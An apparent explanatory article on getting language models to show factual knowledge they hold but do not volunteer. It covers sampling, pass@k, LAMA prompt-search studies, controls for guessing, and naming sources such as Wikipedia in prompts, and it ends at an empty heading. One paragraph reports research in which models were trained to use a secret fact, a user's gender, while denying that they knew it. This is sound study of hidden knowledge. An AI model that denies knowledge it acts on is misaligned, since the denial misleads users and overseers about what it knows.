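# Eliciting knowledge a language model holds but does not volunteer by changing the genre or framing of its output

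## What it means for a model to know something it does not say

A large language model is a program trained to predict text. Training adjusts the model's weights, billions of numbers that come to hold a great deal of information about the world. The model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without a search engine or supplied documents. A plain question does not bring out all of this knowledge. A model that gives a wrong name in a chat window may give the right one when the prompt asks for an encyclopedia article, or when the prompt breaks off in the middle of a sentence like those in the training text. Elicitation is any method of getting a model to show knowledge or an ability it already has. Some of these methods change the framing, which is everything in the prompt that sets what kind of text is to follow: its genre, source, author, format and length.

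The running example in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) is that the rock band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A user could ask in a chat which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, request an encyclopedia entry on Oasis, or paste in the opening of an article about the band, cut off just before the club's name, and let the model finish the sentence.

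The outputs can differ in more than correctness. The chat question yields one name, and if that name is wrong, the user gets little other information. The encyclopedia entry yields dozens of facts without the user asking for each one. The Boardwalk may or may not be among them, and some of the others may be false. The unfinished sentence also yields one name, but it follows about a hundred words of the kind of text that probably contained the fact in the training data. The chat question also goes from club to band, while the article goes from band to club, and a model can succeed in one direction and fail in the other.

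### From probabilities to an answer

A language model does not look anything up. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. GPT-3, the model that OpenAI released in 2020, chose among about 51,000 of them. A separate procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes a fresh set of probabilities for the token after that. Sampling means making the pick at random, in proportion to the probabilities. The probability of a whole answer $a$ to a question $q$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the ones before it:

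$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020), Arram Sabeti used a prompt that told GPT-3 to answer normal questions and to reply "yo be real" to nonsensical ones. When asked how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 gave "yo" a 35.91% probability of being the next token and gave "A", the start of an ordinary answer, 17.50%. The output then depends on the temperature, $T$, a setting that raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales them to add up to one. At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same, and "A" appears in roughly one run out of six. At $T = 0.5$ the ratio of "yo" to "A" grows from about two to one to about four to one. At $T = 0$, by convention, the most probable token is always chosen.

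A low temperature often helps on questions with one right answer, but a model's answer at zero temperature doesn't always show what it knows. A comment in the discussion thread *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* points out that a model at zero temperature can return the same wrong answer every time, even where random sampling followed by ranking would almost always find the right one. Repeating the question at that setting therefore adds no information. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) note in *Inside-Out* that choosing the most likely token at each step can also lead to a wrong answer when the model assigns a higher total probability to a correct one.

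The probabilities also depend on the model's stage of training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two stages. In pre-training, developers train the model to continue all kinds of documents, including books, news articles, code and forum threads. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a bare question, it may write an answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing a quiz. To get an assistant, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and have the model write the assistant's turns. In post-training, they adjust the weights to make helpful and accurate turns more probable and inaccurate or harmful ones less probable.

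Marks and colleagues defend the view that a post-trained model is still a predictor of text, but now predicts what one particular character, the assistant, would write next. They say they are unsure how complete this account is. If it is even roughly right, the chat question is one more framing, with its own habits of length, caution and relevance, rather than a neutral way to read out a model's memory. Default sampling, which means asking a plain question in the chat format and taking the first answer at ordinary settings, tests what the assistant character says under that framing. Marks and colleagues also report that tools for identifying concepts in a base model's internal activity typically work on the post-trained model too. This is evidence that concepts in general survive post-training, but only indirect evidence that single facts do, such as the name of a club.

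### Four reasons for silence

The simplest reason a model leaves out a fact it knows is that nobody asked for it. If a user asks where Oasis first played, a good answer names the place. Adding the line-up, the date and the other bands on the bill would make the answer worse, so an observer can't infer from their absence whether the model knows them. Attempts to have a model write an entire encyclopedia from memory mostly address this kind of omission, because the task is to include everything.

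A model may also fail to state a fact it knows because other kinds of text are more probable at that point. When Sabeti used a longer version of his prompt to ask GPT-3 how a computer hard drive works, the model replied "yo be real", giving that reply twice the probability of the runner-up. When he typed in the first word of an ordinary answer, the model went on to explain, correctly, that a hard drive stores data with a magnetic field. The problem came from his examples, because both of the sample questions that began with "How" were nonsense. After he added two sensible ones, about changing a tire and about radios, the model answered properly, and "yo" was no longer among its ten most probable tokens. The writer Gwern Branwen, in his 2020 essay *GPT 3*, describes the same problem with genres. A few words of prompt could belong to any number of them, and when he wanted literary parodies,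 the model kept drifting into short reviews of famous novels until he wrote the first two or three sentences of a parody himself. Prompts that name a source, a genre or an author address this problem, as do prompts that request several answers at once.

In other cases the model gives the right kind of answer but still gets it wrong, for example by naming a band other than Oasis. The weights hold the fact, but the question does not retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues argue that this is now the main source of factual error in the strongest models. In their tests, these models could reproduce 95–98% of facts when given the surrounding source text, but failed on roughly a quarter to a third when asked directly, without first generating text to think through the answer. Evidence about failed retrieval comes from experiments that restore the encyclopedia passage around a fact, have the model write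 down related facts before it answers, or find that it ranks a right answer highly but never produces it.

Failed retrieval and competition from other kinds of text are easy to confuse because both leave the right words with a small probability. The distribution of the remaining probability helps tell them apart. Framing is the likely cause if the rest is on jokes, refusals and changes of subject, while failed retrieval is more likely if it is on the names of other Manchester bands. Searching for better-worded prompts can help with either problem, which is one reason a gain from rewording does not by itself show its cause.

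Finally, developers may have trained the model not to say what it knows. Ordinary post-training does some of this by making harmful replies less likely. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) created more clear-cut cases by training models to act on a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender but, when asked directly, replied that it had no information about the user's gender. The model used the knowledge in its advice, so the denial cannot be a failure of memory. Because the researchers trained these models to keep secrets, the models cannot show how often anything similar arises by accident.

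### What a sample can prove

On 17 July 2020, Gwern (2020) reminded people trying out GPT-3 that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." His essay explains that the question is whether any prompt works, since the failure of one prompt is very weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Sabeti made the same point in almost the same terms that summer.

A model knows a fact, in this sense, if at least one prompt and choice of settings makes it produce the fact for the right reason. One good example is therefore enough to show that the model knows it, but showing that the model doesn't would require trying every possible prompt, which nobody can do. Gwern compares the situation to an intelligence test given to a child, who can easily fail it on purpose but can hardly ace it by accident. He was writing about GPT-3, a base model, and his evidence was mostly his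 own experience that the great majority of its failures went away once he found a better prompt. The same logic applies to any model, and the results of Calderon and colleagues suggest that the practical problem persists in later ones.

Repeated failures are evidence that a model lacks a piece of knowledge, even though they can't prove it. Taken strictly, the principle would never let anyone conclude that a model lacks knowledge, and no one should work that way. In his own essay, Gwern describes using examples to try to teach GPT-3 to compute parity, where the answer is always 0 or 1. However many examples he added, the model split its probability almost evenly between the two answers. That persistent even split doesn't prove the knowledge is absent, but it is a much better reason to suspect so than one or two wrong answers.

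For repeated sampling from a single prompt, the weight of a failure can be worked out. Let $p$ be the probability that one sampled answer is correct. If the samples are independent, all $k$ of them are wrong with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one is right, known as pass@k, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability $p = 0.001$ on each try. One sample will almost certainly miss it. A hundred samples will find it with a probability of about 9.5%, and a thousand with a probability of about 63%. An experimenter who draws a thousand samples therefore has a 37% chance of seeing only errors and wrongly reporting that the model never gives the right answer. Reducing that risk to 5% would take about 3,000 samples. If a thousand samples are all wrong, the experimenter can rule out a $p$ above roughly 0.3% at the 95% confidence level,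 but only for that prompt at that temperature.

The measure comes from programming, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still defines it the same way. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made it standard with Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, at least one program passed the tests on 70.2%. The best temperature rose with the number of samples. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for 100, because varied attempts are more likely to include a success.

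Since nobody knows $p$ in advance, an experimenter has to estimate pass@k from data. Chen and colleagues draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain at least one success:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If one of 200 answers is correct, pass@100 is exactly one half, because half of all sets of 100 include that answer. The simpler formula gives 39% at the observed rate of 0.005, and on average it underestimates pass@100.

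Drawing more samples does not always produce the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions. All 1,000 answers were wrong for 56% of the questions, including some for which the model's internal states ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones.

### When a right answer is a guess

Proving that a model knows something is harder than Gwern's principle suggests. A correct output may be a guess, and drawing many samples makes a lucky guess more likely. If a model has learned nothing about a minor politician's birthday and names months at random, each sample has a one in twelve chance of being right, so the chance that at least one of 50 samples is right (pass@50) is about 99%. The Boardwalk question has a milder form of the same weakness. A model that knew only that the club was in Manchester and that the question asked for a famous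 band could guess from a short list, with Oasis near the top. The club is harder to guess from the band.

Sabeti's trick of typing in the first word of an answer can elicit text without showing that the model knows what it states. The trick produced a true explanation for the hard drive question, but it also produced the claim that a quoit has two bonks. This claim is a fabrication, meaning specific and plausible text that a model produces without having learned the fact it states, and it reads no differently from a fact the model did learn. Apparent abilities deserve the same suspicion. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, retried the nonsense-spotting prompt with some added examples and the option of saying "I don't know", and published every question he ran with it. GPT-3 rejected some meaningful questions as nonsense and professed ignorance on many easy ones, so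 its earlier successes probably depended partly on the choice of questions.

Researchers guard against lucky answers mainly by choosing facts that are hard to guess. Gekhman and colleagues used relations such as a person's spouse or a book's author. Calderon and colleagues discarded guessable facts and switched thinking off when they tested whether a model had stored a fact, since a model that reasons first may work out an answer it never learned. Where a fact has only a few possible values, the model must be right more often than guessing would be. For the politician's month of birth, the guessing rate is one in twelve, however many samples the experimenter draws.

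## Searching for better-worded prompts

The systematic study of how wording affects recall began with fill-in-the-blank sentences. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), which treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth, Florence. For most relations, the researchers wrote one sentence pattern by hand, such as "x was born in y". They filled in the subject, left the object blank, and had the model rank about 21,000 candidate words. They counted the model as knowing the fact if it ranked the right word first.

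Later work mostly used the largest part of LAMA, which has about 34,000 facts covering 41 relations from the database Wikidata. The best models on it were two sizes of BERT, which Google released in 2018. Unlike a chat model, which writes from left to right, BERT was trained largely to predict hidden words from the text on both sides of them, so filling in a blank is close to its training task. The smaller BERT got 31.1% of the facts right and the larger one 32.3%. BERT ranked the right word among its top ten for around 60% of the facts, so many of the failures were near misses. For example, the larger model gave Rome and Florence almost equal probabilities as the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, but put Rome, the wrong answer, first.

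### The lower-bound argument

Petroni and colleagues noticed that other sentence patterns did better or worse for some relations, and concluded that their scores were a lower bound on the models' knowledge. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2020) built on this observation in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*. They give the example of the prompts "Obama is a ___ by profession" and "Obama worked as a ___". Both test the same fact, but a model's training text may have stated it in wording that resembles only one of them.

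The argument can be written in a line. Let $K$ be the set of facts that the model knows, and $C(t)$ the set it gets right with prompt $t$. If a model can only get right what it knows, then

$$C(t) \subseteq K \quad \text{and so} \quad |C(t)| \le |K| \quad \text{for every prompt } t.$$

Any one prompt therefore gives a minimum, and a better prompt raises it.

To find better prompts, Jiang and colleagues mined Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact, assuming that the words between the two often express the relation. "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" yields "x was born in y". In "The capital of France is Paris", the word "capital" comes before both names, so they also analysed the grammar of each sentence and took the whole phrase that links the names, which yields "capital of x is y". They also paraphrased prompts by machine translation. They translated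 a prompt into German in seven ways, translated each result back into English in seven ways, and kept the versions that the translation system scored as most probable. For example, "x shares a border with y" might become "x adjoins y".

They then had to choose among up to 40 candidates for each relation. They tried every candidate on a separate set of Wikidata facts, none of them in LAMA, and picked the one with the most right answers. They also combined prompts, scoring each possible answer $y$ for a subject $x$ by a weighted sum over the prompts $t_i$:

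$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i \log P(y \mid x, t_i)$$

They learned the weights $w_i$ from the same separate facts. Because the sum uses logarithms, an answer rarely ranks first if one heavily weighted prompt makes it very improbable.

The best single prompt for each relation raised the smaller BERT's accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, and the weighted combination raised it to 39.6%. The larger BERT went from 32.3% to 39.4% and then to 43.9%. For religion, "x who converted to y" scored 60 points higher than "x is affiliated with the y religion". Changing "plays in" to "plays at" raised accuracy on sports players' positions by 23 points.

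The smaller BERT reaches 52.6% if a fact counts as known whenever any candidate prompt elicits the correct answer. Like pass@k with a large $k$, that figure includes lucky guesses.

### When the prompt supplies the answer

The lower-bound argument fails if a model can answer correctly without knowing the facts, which is often possible on LAMA. For example, French is the correct answer to more than half of the native-language questions. Always giving the most common answer for each relation, regardless of the subject, would score 22.0% overall. A prompt that makes common answers more probable can therefore raise the score without retrieving any knowledge from the model.

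Jiang and colleagues saw this danger, so they also reported a stricter average in which each distinct answer counts equally, however often it occurs. Always giving the most common answer scores only 2.2% on this measure. The best single prompts for the smaller BERT scored 22.8%, the same as the handwritten ones. The weighted combination scored 26.6%, a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 8.5 points on the ordinary average.

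A prompt's meaning can reveal part of the answer. The search preferred "x is elected y" to "x has the position of y" for the position a person held. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, object that "elected" rules out professors and favours presidents, whoever x is. Even a word with hardly any meaning can change the answers. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that changing "has the position of" to "has the position of a" raised the share of people for whom BERT answered "bishop" from 9.5% to 50.9%. The true share was 27.3%.

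Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured how much of BERT's performance came from a bias towards certain answers. They built a second set of questions on the same 41 relations in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. Precision with the handwritten prompts fell from 30.36% to 16.47%. BERT's predictions were still concentrated on a few answers. Its five most frequent predictions for a relation covered about 52% of the questions, although the five most frequent right answers covered under 8%. The fall in precision probably overstates the amount of guessing, because an evenly spread set contains more rare answers, and Petroni and colleagues had found that BERT did worse on answers that its training text mentioned less often.

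As a more direct control, Cao and colleagues hid the subject, giving BERT sentences such as "___ was born in ___" and recording its predictions for the second blank. In more than half of the relations, these predictions correlated at above 0.6 with those made when the name was included. The prompts that did best on LAMA were also those whose predictions without a subject were closest to the distribution of correct answers. When the task was to predict where a person worked, "x was born in y" scored 40.25%, while "x used to work in y" scored 11.01%. The birthplace prompt scored higher because the cities it elicits happen to match the answer key much better, even though it expresses the wrong relation.

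Some of the remaining gain came from replacing badly worded handwritten prompts, not from guessing. The pattern for citizenship was "x is y citizen", but the answer key required the name of a country. English grammar calls for an adjective there, and BERT filled the blank for the Norwegian Jens Evensen with "Danish". That pattern scored zero, while "x returned to y", which at least made clear what kind of word belonged in the blank, scored 43.58%.

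Worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. When Cao and colleagues put ten examples before each question, precision rose from 30.36% to 36.23%, mostly because BERT gave an answer of the right type more often. Among candidates of that type, the right answer ranked higher in 33% of cases and lower in 31%, so the examples did little to help BERT tell one city from another.

A prompt can raise precision by containing the answer. Cao and colleagues also put a retrieved paragraph before each question. Precision rose from 34.83% to 64.13% when the paragraph contained the answer, and fell slightly, from 25.37% to 23.26%, when it did not. Hiding the answer inside the paragraph removed only about half of the overall gain, and most of the rest came from cases where the model could reconstruct the hidden word from the surrounding text. So even when the answer has been deleted from a helpful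 passage, a model that gets it right may have inferred it from the passage rather than recalled it.

### Models that cannot know the answer

Zhong and colleagues tested the objection on prompts that a computer had tuned much more aggressively. AutoPrompt, which Taylor Shin and colleagues published in 2020, searches for any string of words that produces right answers on a set of known facts, and the prompts it finds are often gibberish. Zhong and colleagues' own method, OptiPrompt, tunes the lists of numbers that the model receives in place of words. With the smaller BERT, OptiPrompt scored 48.6% on LAMA, compared with 42.2% for AutoPrompt.

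They then repeated the tuning on a network with BERT's architecture but random weights. This network had not been trained on any text, so any fact it got right must have come from the tuning. OptiPrompt still scored 19.9%, compared with 50.8% on the trained model for the same slightly reduced set of facts. Nearly all of the random network's correct answers were the most common answer for the relation. Subtracting its score from the trained model's would overcorrect, because the trained BERT may have learned some of the same facts from its training text.

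AutoPrompt scored 0% on random weights. On the trained BERT, however, its prompt for the position a person held, a string containing "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated", produced "bishop" for every person in the test. A tuning method that fails to exploit a random network can still exploit a trained one, so passing this control does not rule out exploitation.

For that reason, Zhong and colleagues also split the LAMA facts by how easy they were to guess. They trained three simple predictors on the tuning data: a word-count classifier and two versions of BERT with some or all of its weights reset to random values. The classifier learned, for instance, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. They labeled a fact easy if at least one of the three predictors got it right, and hard otherwise.

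| Prompts, tested on the smaller BERT | Hard facts | Easy facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.3% | 41.5% | 31.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues, single prompts | 25.6% | 47.0% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 26.7% | 68.2% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0% | 75.6% | 48.6% |

On the hard facts, the gain from Jiang and colleagues' single prompts falls from 3.0 points to 1.3, and AutoPrompt's falls from 11.1 to 2.4. OptiPrompt keeps 8.7 of its 17.5 points, which is decent evidence that tuning can also bring out knowledge. Zhong and colleagues caution that some hard facts may still be predictable in ways their three predictors missed. They did not test the weighted combination behind the 39.6% figure or run Jiang and colleagues' prompts on random weights, so it remains unclear how much of that gain was recall. The controls do show that occupation, the relation in the Obama example, was a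 poor case for the search. The handwritten prompt got 0.6% of occupations right and the replacement got none. One of the highest-ranked candidates was "___ and actors x", which reflects how many people in Wikidata are actors.

Experimenters should therefore test any new prompt on a model that cannot know the answer. For tuned prompts, this can be a network with random weights, as long as they tune the prompt again on that network. A random network is no use for testing a fixed English sentence, because it cannot read English and will fail however much the sentence gives away. For ordinary wording, it is better to keep the trained model and remove from the prompt what the model would need to recall the fact, as Cao and colleagues did by hiding the subject. An experimenter could replace the Boardwalk with an invented Manchester club and ask which famous band played its first gig there. If the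 model names Oasis about as often as before, its right answer to the real question is weak evidence of recall.

Wu and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by dropping the wording. Their prompts are bare lists of pairs, such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", from which the model has to infer that a birth year comes next. On four open models of the Llama 2 generation, these lists extracted 61% of facts on average, against 45% for human-written prompts and 32% for the kind of prompts that Jiang and colleagues had mined. The wordings found by searching on BERT evidently don't work well on language models in general. When the models chose from a fixed list of answers instead, the lists of pairs scored 78% and human wording 71%, so much of the lists' advantage came from showing what form the answer should take. The pairs are also a small sample of the right answers, so they may give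 the model some idea of which answers are common.

### Sensitivity to wording in later models

Wording still affects larger models' answers. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave at least two different answers to paraphrases of the same benchmark question in 15–30% of cases. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested five phrasings on 31 models, measuring whether each model followed its memory or a contradictory statement in the prompt. Changing the phrasing shifted results by 6.6 to 16.4 percentage points in GPT-2 and by much more in modern models, though this experiment is only indirect evidence about plain recall.

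The most relevant results come from *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models, the newest from 2025, on reworded questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. The study discarded paraphrases whose meaning had drifted and turned off random sampling, so that differences in the answers came from the wording. Rewording typically changed average accuracy by no more than five points. But for up to 23% of individual questions, the grade on the original wording differed from the majority grade across all the wordings.

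That figure overstates how much knowledge appears and disappears, because the factual answers were graded correct, incorrect or not attempted, and some changes were only between the last two grades. GPT-3.5's grade changed on 21.8% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It was right on only 9.1% of them with the original wording and on 6.8% by majority. At most 15.9% of the questions can therefore have moved into or out of the correct group, so at least 5.9% must have moved between a wrong answer and no answer.

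Rewording a prompt can change the answers to individual questions while barely changing average accuracy. When two answers are nearly tied, as Rome and Florence were for Conti, a slight rewording can make the model's answer right or wrong, and across many questions the gains and losses roughly cancel out. Calderon and colleagues likewise found that paraphrase alone made no significant difference. Jiang and colleagues could choose their prompts using facts whose answers they already had, an advantage an ordinary user lacks. Faghih and colleagues report that having a model paraphrase a question for itself recovers some of the missed answers, but in their main comparison GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on SimpleQA with the original wording and 38.4% by majority over the rewordings.

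## Naming a source, a genre or an author in the prompt

Some prompts change the kind of text the model is asked to write by mentioning Wikipedia, requesting a textbook chapter, or telling the model that it is a historian. A paraphrased question still asks for a short chat reply. Some kinds of text state a given fact far more often than others, so changing the genre could matter more than paraphrasing the question.

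### A prompt as a choice among kinds of text

Suppose that a prompt $x$ leaves some doubt about which genre $g$ should follow. The probability that the output states a fact $f$ is then a sum over the genres:

$$p(f \mid x) = \sum_g p(g \mid x)\, p(f \mid g, x)$$

The probability that a model states a fact depends on how much weight the prompt puts on each genre and how often the fact appears when the model writes in that genre. In an invented case with only two genres, the model names the Boardwalk with probability 0.6 in an encyclopedia entry on Oasis and 0.05 in a chat reply about the band. A prompt that puts a weight of 0.1 on encyclopedia text yields the fact with probability $0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.105$. Raising that weight to 0.9 gives $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.545$. The fact then appears about five times as often, with no change to the model's parameters.

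The equation is only the law of total probability and would hold for any way of sorting text. It is useful only if a few words can shift the genre weights a long way and the genres differ a great deal in how often they state the fact. Either assumption could easily be false. If the user asks outright which club hosted the first Oasis concert, a reply in almost any genre will name a club, so changing the genre helps much less. Reweighting cannot raise the probability above 0.6, the figure for the better genre, unless the prompt also improves recall within that genre.

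A prompt can also make a true fact appear more often without making the model's claims more accurate. Suppose that the encyclopedia entry names a wrong club with probability 0.3 and the chat reply does so with probability 0.02. The same change of prompt then raises the probability of a wrong club from 0.048 to 0.272. Of the outputs that name a club, 69% were right before the change and 67% after. The prompt would look like a great success if an experiment counted only how many true facts appear, but checking the accuracy of each claim would show no benefit.

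Reynolds and McDonell (2021) gave an early statement of this idea in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They argued that GPT-3, a base model, resembles "a superposition of authors" more than a single author, because its probabilities cover all the ways that any person could continue a prompt. A good prompt therefore has to be consistent with the wanted continuation and inconsistent with the unwanted ones. When a prompt said "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence, GPT-3 often wrote another French sentence. Putting quotation marks around the sentence made this less likely. Labelling one line "French:" and the next "English:" left hardly any reasonable continuation except a translation.

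They measured the effect with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. When they repeated OpenAI's original test without worked examples, the larger of two GPT-3 models scored 18.7, compared with 33.3 with the two labels. In many of the failures under OpenAI's prompt, the model wrote more French or a row of underscores, like a blank in a student's exercise, instead of a translation. This fits the mixture account well, since the lost probability had gone to other kinds of text. However, translation is only one task, and it does not test the recall of single facts.

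One prompt in the same experiment described a "masterful French translator" who was about to translate the phrase flawlessly. It scored 32.9 on the larger model, no better than the bare labels, but beat them by three points on the smaller model. Reynolds and McDonell also recommend naming a well-known figure, or staging a dialogue between a teacher and a student, as shorthand for qualities that would take paragraphs to describe. They give no scores for this advice. In one of their demonstrations, GPT-3 continues a story about a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer any question, and the machine's screen shows Elon Musk's name for a question about making artificial general intelligence safe.

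### "According to Wikipedia"

The most direct test of naming a source is *According to* (Weller, Marone and colleagues, 2023). The researchers added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" after a question to encourage the model to quote trusted text it had memorized. They tested eight such phrases on the ChatGPT of the time, along with three expected to have the opposite effect, such as a request to use information from Reddit.

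To measure quotation they devised the QUIP-Score, short for Quoted Information Precision. It takes every run of 25 consecutive characters in an output $Y$, about five words each, and reports the share that occurs word for word in a corpus $C$:

$$\text{QUIP}(Y; C) = \frac{\text{number of 25-character runs in } Y \text{ that occur in } C}{\text{number of 25-character runs in } Y}$$

An output of 100 characters contains 76 runs of 25 characters. If it copies Wikipedia exactly except for one wrong digit in the middle, at most 25 of those runs fail to match, and the score is still about 67%. A correct paraphrase that shares no run of 25 characters with Wikipedia scores zero. The score therefore measures copying, and it indicates accuracy only to the extent that copied text tends to be true.

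Weller and colleagues checked that link by hand. They sorted answers into four bands by score, read 50 from each, and judged 20% of the answers in the lowest band to be hallucinations, compared with 6% in the highest. Part of this difference may come from the questions. They also found that models quote more when the training text often mentions a question's subject and answer together, and models are most likely to know those facts anyway.

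For questions with short answers, ChatGPT answered before explaining, and the researchers scored how much of the explanation was quotation. Because the answer came first, any gain in accuracy cannot come from reciting a passage before answering, which is a different technique. The table gives results for six of the prompts on Natural Questions, a set of queries typed into a search engine, and TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions.

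| Phrase added to the question | QUIP-Score, Natural Questions | Right answers, Natural Questions | Right answers, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 32.9% | 77.8% |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3 | 34.8% | 78.8% |
| Use only what can be attributed to Wikipedia | 37.0 | 33.9% | 76.6% |
| Claim to be an expert Wikipedia editor | 33.0 | 30.2% | 73.2% |
| Claim to have found a direct quote on Wikipedia | 33.8 | 27.6% | 70.1% |
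| Use information from Reddit | 26.5 | 31.6% | 75.8% |

The phrase that produced the most quotation raised accuracy by one point on Natural Questions and lowered it by 1.2 on TriviaQA. The plainest of the eight phrases gave the best accuracy and was the only one to improve on the bare question for TriviaQA. A phrase that claimed to have a direct quote at hand lowered accuracy by more than five points on Natural Questions and nearly eight on TriviaQA, possibly because it committed the model to producing a quotation whether or not it had memorized a suitable one. Asking for Reddit removed much of Wikipedia's wording but lowered accuracy by only one or two points. The source named in the prompt affected the wording of ChatGPT's explanations much more than the accuracy of its answers.

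Quoting the wrong passage does not help either. A version of the open model GPT-J had to complete Smokey the Bear's slogan, "Only you can prevent forest fires." When the prompt named Wikipedia, the model incorrectly answered "remember" and supported this with an explanation of human memory that overlapped more with Wikipedia than its first attempt had.

The older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 benefited more than ChatGPT. Its accuracy rose by 20.6% on Natural Questions and 5.3% on TriviaQA, relative to its starting scores. For the smaller models, Weller and colleagues obtained the answer in a separate step before they added the phrase, so the results for those models show only changes in quotation. Naming other sources also helped to some extent. Naming the US tax code raised ChatGPT's overlap with it from 4.4 to 13.3 and its accuracy on tax cases from 52% to 55%. Naming PubMed, a database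 of medical research, raised scores on two sets of medical questions by about a point.

Telling the model to respond with information from Wikipedia roughly doubled quotation in FLAN-T5, which had been trained to follow instructions, but made almost no difference to a T5 model without that training. This result fits the mixture account poorly, because if the word "Wikipedia" simply shifted weight towards encyclopedia text, any model trained on Wikipedia should respond to it. ChatGPT and FLAN-T5 may have been following an instruction more than recognizing a genre, since web pages seldom introduce a Wikipedia article with such an instruction.

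There is good evidence that naming a source increases quotation from it. The evidence that it improves accuracy is weaker. The best phrase raised accuracy by a point or two on ChatGPT and by more on one older model, but several phrases that sound just as sensible lowered it. OpenAI has since replaced both models several times. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) used the QUIP-Score to train models to quote, so that they do it without a special phrase in the prompt.

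### Source labels in the training text

A source name in the prompt might have more effect if the model had seen such names in front of documents throughout its training. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They placed each document's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, above its text for the first 90% of training, then left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, against 55.7% for one trained on the same amount of text in the standard way. The standard model needed 50% more text to match it.

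They then put a web address above the test questions, choosing one to suit each benchmark without trying alternatives. Some of the sites did not exist. For a set of elementary science questions, the address was www.factquizmaster.com. The average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2% for the model trained on addresses and from 55.7% to 55.8% for the standard model. On this evidence, putting a reputable web address above a question barely helps a model trained in the standard way.

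The standard model did respond to addresses in other ways. When Gao and colleagues had both models write freely after en.wikipedia.org, both produced less toxic text than with no address. As with ChatGPT and Reddit, naming the source changed the manner of the output more readily than its accuracy.

Addresses mattered more when the prompt contained no worked examples. In that setting, the model trained on addresses scored 54.7% without an address on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. It scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The main comparison gave the models five worked examples per question, which already show what kind of answer should follow. Some of the six-point gain probably came because the trivia site's address also indicated the kind of answer expected, much as lists of solved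 pairs did for Wu and colleagues.

In a further experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, so that documents from one site still shared a label but the label meant nothing. The average was again 56.7%, so the benefit during training comes from marking which documents belong together. An invented address at test time must work differently, because the model can only have responded to the words in it.

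In the second, they kept the addresses in place until the end of training and then tested the model without them. Its average was 50.3%, more than five points below the standard model. A model trained only on labelled text can evidently come to depend on the labels, and testing it without them will understate what it can do. However, the benchmarks mix knowledge with common sense and reasoning, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure lost recall.

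Labels may also affect how much a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on made-up biographies that gave each person random details, such as a birth date, university and employer. Nobody could guess these random facts, so the researchers could calculate how many bits a model had stored. With enough repetition, the models stored about two bits per weight.

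Allen-Zhu and Li then diluted the useful biographies with junk. One eighth of the training text described people whose facts appeared 100 times each. The rest described people from a pool of 100 million, who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. The amount of useful knowledge the model stored fell by a factor of 20, even though it had seen every useful fact as often as before. When they put one special token in front of each useful biography, the amount fell by only a factor of two. The model was not told what the token meant, so it must have learned from the data that the token marked text worth learning. When the other seven eighths repeated the facts of only 1,000 people, the junk did not reduce the amount of useful knowledge stored.

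Allen-Zhu and Li liken the token to writing "wikipedia.org" at the head of every Wikipedia paragraph, and expect large gains from doing this with real web pages. Gao and colleagues later measured a much smaller gain, one point on average, although benchmark scores are hard to compare with stored bits. The tenfold improvement is in what the model stores in its weights during training, so it isn't evidence that a user can recover facts from a finished model by typing the name of a website.

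### Expert personas

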